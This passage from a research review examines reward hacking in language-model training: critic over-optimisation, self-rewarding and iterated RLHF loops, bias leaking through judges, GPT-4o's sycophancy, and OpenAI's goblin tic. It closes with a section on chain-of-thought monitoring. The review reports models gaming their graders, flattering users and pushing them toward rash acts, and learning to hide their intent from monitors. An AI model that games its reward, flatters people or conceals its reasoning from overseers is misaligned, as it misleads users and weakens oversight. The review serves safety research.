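Ackermann and colleagues leave the grader alone and change how the policy learns from it. They argue that a hacked answer often sits on a sharp peak of the proxy reward. An odd string of brackets may fool the critic, for example, while a slightly different string does not. A good solution can usually survive small changes in wording. They therefore penalise the policy when the reward changes steeply around its current parameters:

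maximise J − γ‖∇J‖²

J is the expected reward, ‖∇J‖ is the size of its gradient, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The program moves the parameters slightly along the gradient, recalculates the gradient there, and uses the difference to adjust the update towards parameters where the gradient is smaller. In one set of maths runs, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

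The table shows accuracy on the school maths problems. In every row except the first and last, the small Qwen critic supplied the reward.

| Training | 0.5-billion-parameter policy | 1.5-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Critic, no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Critic, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Critic, gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Fixed program, gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% |

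The gradient penalty prevented the collapse and worked better than the KL penalty, but a fixed program was still a better grader than the critic. In separate experiments with reward models, a 3-billion-parameter policy won 59.2% of its comparisons with reference answers when trained with the gradient penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. GPT-4.1-nano supplied the preferences for those reward models and also judged the results.

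These policies are all small, and the mathematical argument treats answers as points in a continuous space, although text is discrete. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also fail when a wrong answer and those similar to it all score highly. They didn't see this happen, but a critic's preference for long answers could cause it, because changing a few words barely alters an answer's length. If so, the penalty would do little to prevent the padded answers that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

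### Stopping in time

A developer can also keep the copy of the policy from before its quality fell. The proxy reward doesn't help identify that copy, because in all four runs of Mahmoud and colleagues it was highest at or near the end of training. The direct solution is to measure a reference reward at intervals, as Yang, Guo and colleagues did, but that requires a better grader and paying to use it repeatedly.

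Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each question. They then calculate how probable the same policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

If the policy gives each token a typical probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is ln(0.40/0.50), or about −0.22. A gap of zero would mean the policy already writes as if it had seen the rubric. In the four main runs, the gap closely followed the reference reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Across three sizes of medical policy trained with the weak critic, stopping at the gap's peak gave a reference reward at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45%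 to 1.81% below when stopping at the proxy reward's peak.

The gap measures quality by the rubric, so it can't detect anything the rubric omits. With the strong critic, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

Other warning signs can be detected without the rubric. In Ackermann and colleagues' runs, the gradient grew when reward hacking began. The researchers who planted biases built an agent that reads training logs, compares early answers with late ones, and searches for the step where a suspicious behavior took hold. On six hacked runs, its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. Each run had one strong planted bias, which is easier to spot than several weak ones, and the comparison included only hacked runs, so it didn't measure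 false alarms.

After stopping training, a developer could ask experts what has gone wrong and then resume. Ackermann and colleagues note that updating the grader with new data from the current policy goes back to the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, but is costly. With a critic, the experts could read recent high-scoring answers and add criteria that penalize the faults they find. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding such criteria and updating rubrics during training, but tested neither. The nearest evidence comes from a toy task by Moya and colleagues, in which audits that were never wrong nearly eliminated hacking. Changing the rubric also changes what a score means, so the developer would need a separate, fixed reference to tell whether the policy had improved after the pause.

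### A human reward model and a critic under the same pressure

None of these training experiments combines a critic with a reward model fitted to human preferences. Ackermann and colleagues tested reward models and critics separately, and their reward models used preferences from language models. OpenAI's work on rule-based rewards did combine the two, but it mainly compared finished policies. *AutoRule* found that a critic's rules kept quality steadier late in training, but its preference labels came from a language model, so it doesn't show whether mixing in human feedback delays over-optimisation.

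A mixture of graders could also fail if the policy concentrates on whichever grader is easier to score well on, as Liu and colleagues found with easy rewards. Ackermann and colleagues saw the same effect on maths problems with two fixed rewards, one for the right answer and one for the right format. The policy concentrated on the format and reached 52.1% accuracy, compared with 56.2% when the gradient penalty limited this.

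Combining a critic with a human reward model should help most where the two have different weaknesses. People may dislike the bloated answers that rubrics encourage, in which case the human reward model would give those answers lower scores and offset the critic's error. But hurried raters tend to favour long, confident answers, and a reward model fitted to their choices could push the policy in the same direction as the rubric. To find out which happens, researchers could repeat the experiment of Mahmoud and colleagues with a human reward model added to the critic's score, and have careful human judges compare the policy's answers at several points during training.

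## Experiments on errors carried from one round of training to the next

Developers often use one generation of a model to help train the next. DeepSeek had an earlier model choose the better answers for R1's reward model, and Google uses earlier Gemini models to write some of its training prompts. An error in one round's critic can therefore affect the next round's critic as well as the policy.

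### How a small error could grow over two rounds

Suppose a critic slightly overrates answers that end with a needless summary. Training a policy on its scores makes such answers more common. If the developer builds the next critic from that policy or its answers, the new critic may overrate these answers even more.

The numbers in this example are invented. At first, 10% of answers end with a needless summary, and the critic scores those answers 0.1 points too high on a scale from 0 to 1. With β = 0.1, the exact solution with a KL penalty multiplies the odds of a summary by exp(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7, so 23% of answers now have one. If the next critic's error grows in proportion to that share, from 0.1 to 0.23, a second round that starts from the trained policy multiplies the odds by about 10, and 75% of answers end with a summary. Other choices for the second round give very different results.

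| Second round | Answers with a needless summary |
|---|---|
| New critic with the larger error (0.23) | 75% |
| Same critic as before (0.1) | 45% |
| New critic with half the original error (0.05) | 33% |
| Error removed, training continues from the trained policy | 23% |
| Error removed, training restarts from the original policy | 10% |

Even an unchanged critic raises the share to 45%, so a habit that grows from round to round doesn't prove that the critic's error is growing. To show amplification, researchers need to measure the critic's error directly. Correcting the critic also doesn't remove a habit the policy has already learned.

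### A model that grades its own answers

The feedback loop is most direct when one model is both policy and critic. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this setup with Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 grading examples that they had checked against human rankings.

In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and graded each one three times with a five-point rubric. The researchers paired the answers with the highest and lowest average scores, then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO makes the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely relative to the lower-scoring one, and it doesn't require a separate reward model. The updated model wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

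| Measure | Before self-grading | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Pairs ranked in the same order as people ranked them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answers given full marks that people also ranked highest | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval, relative to the first model | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
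| Score on NQ, a test of factual questions | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |

The model became a slightly better grader overall, which is evidence against amplification. But people wrote the answers in the grading test, so the test couldn't show whether the model overrated its own increasingly long answers. A constant preference for long answers could have caused the growth in length, as in the second row of the invented example. Yuan and colleagues didn't measure whether that preference became stronger.

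Human judgements support some of the improvement. The researchers compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote them, and later versions beat a model trained only on the human-written instruction examples by a wider margin than earlier ones did. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually, but two rounds of self-grading were too few to show when. They also left open whether reward hacking could occur.

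*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for a loop with a different reward, the log-probability the model assigns to its own answer. At β = 1, the exact solution for each round squares the odds between two answers, so an answer twice as likely as another becomes 4 times as likely after one round and 16 times after two. This helps when the right answer is already the more likely one, but entrenches the mistake when a wrong answer is. A critic with a rubric can give an unlikely answer a high score, so these guarantees don't automatically apply to training with such a critic.

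### Fresh labels in each round

In each round of iterated RLHF, the developer collects comparisons of the latest policy's answers, fits a new reward model and trains the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model stood in for human raters and compared answers to 1,000 prompts per round.

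Over-optimisation shrank over successive rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved a KL distance of about 200 from its starting model. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive scores even at large distances. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and a small gap between the proxy and gold scores remained.

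Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Using only the latest comparisons worked less well, as did averaging reward models from different rounds, though the gap between averaging and pooling the data was smaller for larger reward models. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most reliable choice. Policies carried over from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round. They didn't recover even with better reward models, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds.

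This is good evidence for fresh labels, but it comes from ideal conditions. The gold model applied the same standard in every round, and its judgements defined quality, so the labels contained no errors. If a biased critic supplied the new labels, pooling them would add more examples of the same mistake. New human labels also won't correct a preference for long answers if the raters share it.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining the reward model can also fail because the policy keeps moving towards answers that the reward model overrates, often of a kind that its training data barely covers. Retraining may correct those scores, but by then the policy has moved towards other overrated answers. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting loss of quality alignment collapse.

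They model the process as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and takes the follower's response into account. The policy is the leader and the reward model is the follower. Ordinary training ignores the way that the policy's answers will change the next reward model, so Gauthier and colleagues add a correction. In its simplest form, with U as true quality, the policy trains on:

r − γ(r − U)‖∇r‖²

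Here γ sets the strength of the correction, and ‖∇r‖ measures how sensitive the score is to the reward model's parameters. The correction lowers the reward for overrated answers and raises it for underrated ones. Developers don't know U, but they can estimate the direction of the error from the last retraining. If that retraining lowered an answer's score from 2.0 to 1.4, the reward model had probably overrated it, so the policy gets less reward for it.

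In a simulation with a known best answer, ordinary training approached that answer and then drifted away. The reward model was a small network trained on only the 50 most recent examples. Using a larger network or keeping all past data largely prevented the drift, but keeping 500 examples didn't consistently help. The simulation used true quality as its training labels, so the labels didn't pass on errors. The drift occurred because the reward model couldn't represent or retain the right scores.

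Gauthier and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy for 500 rounds. Another small Llama model supplied the preferences, and Qwen3.5-9B judged the finished policies on TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers avoid common falsehoods. The corrected policy won 63.2% of decided comparisons with the ordinary one, but its correction had access to the preference model's judgements when selecting answers. The version that estimated errors from changes in scores won 54.6% and tied on 374 of the 817 questions. These results favour the correction, but they don't show that the ordinary policy got worse from round to round.

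Neither study used human raters. Both suggest keeping old comparisons when adding new ones, which costs much less than collecting more human labels.

### Judges that favour related models

A judge can also overrate a policy because a model related to the judge wrote the policy's training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against one another.

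Li and colleagues' preference leakage score measures how much better a copy does with its related judge. If the related judge gives it a 60% win rate and the other judge gives it 40%, the related judge's rate is 10 points above the 50% average, an excess of 20%. The score is the average of this excess over both copies in a comparison. The table shows the scores for a Mistral model when the two sources were GPT-4o and Gemini.

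| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, but an older series | 2.8% |

The second row is the most relevant to repeated training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral model on a large model's answers, then fine-tuned a second Mistral model on the first one's answers. The large model's bias towards the second Mistral model was almost as strong as its bias towards the first.

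Much of the bias came from style and formatting. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their distinctive style cut the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges did poorly when asked to identify their own students' answers, so their bias probably didn't depend on recognising them.

This experiment tests evaluation and doesn't train a policy on the judge's scores. In the condition closest to critic feedback, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the students on human-written answers, then used DPO to train them on GPT-4o's or Gemini's choices between existing answers. Leakage fell to 5.2%, so training on a model's judgements passed on much less of the bias than training on its text.

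For GPT-4o and Llama, leakage was close to zero with both student models. This could mean that neither judge favoured its own student, or that both had the same bias, because the score only compares judges with each other.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a form of transfer they called subliminal learning. In the experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model is told that it loves cats and then continues lists of numbers. A program removes outputs that contain anything other than numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the remaining lists becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found this effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model.

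Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small add-on to the model's parameters, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also usually faded when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) differed between training and testing. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the training prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

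A critic normally supplies scores, not text to imitate. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choices alone can pass on a trait. A neutral Qwen model wrote five lists of numbers per prompt. The researchers then measured how much more probable each list became under a second copy of the model when that copy was told it loved a certain animal. For each prompt, they used the list with the largest increase as the preferred answer and the list with the smallest as the rejected one.

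Training on these pairs raised the student's preference for the animal relative to a control, and reversing the pairs lowered it. In some cases a second round strengthened the effect, which is the most direct evidence in these experiments that it can grow across rounds. But the method isolates the judge's bias by subtracting a neutral score, whereas an ordinary critic's verdict mostly reflects things other than its bias.

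In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) came closer to real critic training. They used GRPO with the judge's full score and a KL penalty. Small Llama and Qwen policies wrote numbers or made-up syllables. The judge was usually the policy's own starting model with an added preference for an animal. To isolate the effect of that preference, they compared each run with one whose judge preferred a different animal.

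Transfer occurred in 17 of the 46 valid combinations of model, animals and type of text. The effect was typically small, changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. In several of these combinations, the policy's choice of animal hardly changed. Removing only the difference between the judges' scores eliminated the transfer, which is strong evidence that the scores carried it. Judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers also influenced the policy's answers in some cases.

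The reward was the probability that the judge assigned to the text, not a grade against a rubric. That probability can reflect weak associations between a word in the judge's instructions and particular letters or numbers. In three of six cases, a preference for an animal transferred even when the judge was told that it hated that animal. A critic that returns only pass or fail on written criteria would probably transmit less of this signal, but Kim and Choi didn't test that.

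### Using a critic from another family

Several of these results support using a critic from another model family. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other family, because the same preference raised the scores of different strings in each family. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found weaker transfer between models than within one. It traced a trait to a direction in the model's internal activity, which matched the model's own text better than text from another model.

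A judge from the same model family as the policy may offer less protection than an unrelated one. Li and colleagues still measured some leakage when the judge and the source were different models from the same series, so a developer can't assume that a newer or larger model from the policy's family is independent enough.

Models from different companies share many ordinary grading mistakes, so a critic from another model family protects less against those mistakes than against hidden signals specific to one model.

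### Retraining the critic alongside the policy

A frozen critic can start to give poor feedback as the policy changes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes Meta-Rewarding, a successor to self-rewarding training. Meta-Rewarding's developers argued that a judge that stops improving limits the feedback and causes reward hacking. In their method, the model grades both its answers and its own judgements, and DPO trains it on both sets of grades. They added a separate measure against length bias, which suggests they didn't expect better judging alone to remove it.

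Grading accuracy improved in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, which supports retraining, but a model that grades its own grading can still miss the same fault at every level. The second-round increase that Magistrali and colleagues saw shows that repeating the process can strengthen a bias when every judgement comes from the same kind of model. Retraining the critic partly on verifiable rewards, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2, is safer in principle because those rewards don't depend on the critic's judgements, though they may not correct how it grades essays.

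A developer could test directly for amplification by keeping a fixed set of answers in two versions, one with a needless summary and one without, and having each new critic score both. If the average difference between the two scores grew from round to round while people's ratings of the same answers stayed constant, the critic's error would be growing. The developer could then repeat the test with a frozen critic, a critic retrained on its own judgements and a critic retrained on fresh human labels.

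## What has gone wrong in released models

Most of the training experiments used small policies, and in some of them the researchers planted the bias themselves. A developer who traces a fault in a released model to its reward has evidence from a frontier model in everyday use and can search the real training records. But nobody trains a second copy of the model without the suspected signal, so there is no control group. The developer also decides which faults to investigate and publish. OpenAI has published two detailed accounts of this kind, one about flattery and one about goblins, and neither attributes the fault to a critic.

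### A new reward signal in GPT-4o

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

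The GPT‑4o update had made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a single-minded pursuit of human approval, in which a model may exploit the quirks of the people evaluating its answers instead of improving them. By that description, sycophancy is reward hacking in which people are the graders. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If the model had encouraged one in 10,000 of them to do something rash, that would be 50,000 people.

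OpenAI builds such an update by testing many small changes to training separately and then combining them in one model. Its reinforcement learning uses several reward signals at once. These measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, among others. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI still considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

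An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the reward, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. Two changes then each raise that share by 10 percentage points. With either change alone, the honest answer still wins, by 0.71 to 0.69, so testing the changes separately would find nothing wrong. With both, ratings make up 40% of the reward and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

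OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights on its reward signals or said whether its primary signal comes from a reward model, a critic or a mixture. The signal it added came from users, so the case shows a risk of mixing rewards rather than a failure of a critic. Google's RL*F carries the same risk, because changing either of its graders can alter how much the other counts.

Users' ratings also differ from the comparisons used to fit a reward model. A user sees one answer, has no instructions on what to look for, and rates it only if they feel like it. Someone who gets praise for a bad business plan may click thumbs-up months before the plan fails. OpenAI acknowledged in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It said it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight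 to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction will be difficult to turn into a reward, because training needs a score for each answer, and a person's satisfaction months later depends on many answers and many other things.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* says OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, without calling them new. The longer account describes them as an additional reward signal introduced with this update. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary, quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who believed this was the first time the company had added such a reward. He thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because he doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong. Keeping only the thumbs-down ratings would probably be safer, but users may give a thumbs-down to a correction they didn't want to hear.

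It is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that each of the changes may have contributed. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. The rollback removed all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. To isolate their effect, OpenAI would have had to retrain the update without the ratings, keep everything else the same, and compare the two models.

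### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before launch.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No specific test for sycophancy |
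| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers thought its behaviour slightly off |

The A/B test failed because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had just begun to reward, so it couldn't serve as an independent reference reward. Any developer could run into this problem. The side-by-side preferences added little protection, since people who enjoy flattery may also choose it in a comparison.

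The lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, and OpenAI says its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company also had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of its pre-launch checks.

The staff who tested the model by hand came closest to finding the fault. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh good test results against the testers' vague unease. It launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call". The case is a good reason to take testers' impressions seriously, but it doesn't show how reliable they are. Testers may have had similar doubts about other updates that turned out fine, and OpenAI doesn't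 report how often that happened.

OpenAI changed its launch process after the rollback. It began adding sycophancy evaluations and said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality would block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block a release. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It didn't say whether the thumbs signal would stay in the reward.

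### Goblins from a reward for one personality

One remedy OpenAI offered in April 2025 was to let users choose among several default personalities. Training for that kind of feature later caused a much less serious fault, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces in more detail.

Users complained that GPT-5.1, which OpenAI launched in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. While staff were investigating its verbal habits, a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to check those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became still more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

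"Nerdy", a personality that users could select, produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Nerdy's system prompt told the model to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

A playful prompt could explain some of that difference, but not why the habit kept growing from model to model. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the policy wrote during reinforcement learning that contained the creature words with its answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

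This comparison is better evidence than anything in the GPT-4o accounts because it holds the task constant and uses the scores directly. It doesn't show whether the creature words themselves raised the scores. Answers with goblins in them were probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. OpenAI could separate the two effects by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again. The distinction may matter little for the policy, since creature words appeared more often in high-scoring answers in either case and training therefore made them more likely. In the experiments with planted biases, policies also learned a feature sooner when it already tended to accompany success.

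The habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet during training these mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. A developer therefore can't assume that a flawed reward for one style will affect only that style, even if few users select it.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through its training data. The reward made creature words more common in the model's answers, and OpenAI used some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model use the words even more. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

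OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. Goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy option. OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex to suppress these words.

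This is the closest real case to the laboratory experiments on errors that pass from one round of training to the next. The habit grew across several releases, but the case doesn't show that the grader's own error grew. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 trained on the faulty reward as well as the contaminated examples, so either or both could have caused its extra mentions of goblins. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from a critic, a reward model or something else, so the case isn't evidence against critics in particular.

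Both faults were easy to notice. Users can tell when a chatbot flatters them excessively, and a developer can count mentions of goblins with a text search. A reward that slightly favoured overconfident medical answers would be much harder to find, because it would produce no odd word to search for and patients might like the answers. No published report attributes a fault to a critic, but that is weak evidence that critics have caused none.

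### Keeping the chain of thought away from graders

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Developers call this text the chain of thought and monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model intending to cheat is easier to monitor if that intention appears in its chain of thought.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives guidelines for reinforcement learning on frontier models. It recommends that automated graders not see the chain of thought, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. The aim is to avoid training models to evade monitoring.

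Suppose a critic reads "the tests cover only two cases, so I'll write code for just those" and gives the program a low score. Training then makes both the cheating and the admission less likely. If the program would have passed without the admission, the policy can most easily recover the lost reward by cheating without mentioning it.

*The Most Forbidden Technique*, a 2025 commentary by Zvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that training a chain of thought to meet specific criteria, such as not thinking about reward hacking, may improve performance in the short run. But this training doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour, and it can cause a model to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong optimisation pressure on frontier models' chains of thought.

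Anthropic has accidentally exposed chains of thought to the reward function more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects the company's disclosures. In a risk report on Claude Mythos, Anthropic said that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought. The error had gone unnoticed for a long time and had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The Opus 4.6 system card had already disclosed a different error, which exposed far fewer episodes, mostly near the end of training.

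Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after finding the earlier error. That seems fair, since the later disclosure concerned the same kind of exposure on a larger scale. The exposure alone doesn't prove that any of these models learned to disguise its reasoning. The effect depends on how much the chain of thought influenced the scores, and a grader that mostly judged the final answer would have put little pressure on the chain of thought.

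A grader that can't see the chain of thought may miss a hack that only the reasoning reveals. OpenAI's other guidelines, as reported by The Indian Express, partly make up for this. OpenAI suggests using AI agents and manual review to clean up the training data, and adjusting graders to penalise models that try to exploit a test environment. It also recommends live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. If a monitor finds a hack in the chain of thought, staff can repair the task or the grader without making the reasoning part of the reward. Choosing repairs by reading the chain of thought still puts some indirect pressure on it, but probably much less than scoring it at every step.

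Even a perfect separation wouldn't guarantee a chain of thought that developers can rely on. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well OpenAI's models can reason without writing anything out, and how well they can control what they write in the chain of thought. Either ability could help a model hide its plans from a monitor. They found that better text prediction in the base model and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control over the chain of thought. They call these measures imperfect, but expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. OpenAI now tests for this during training and again before deployment.
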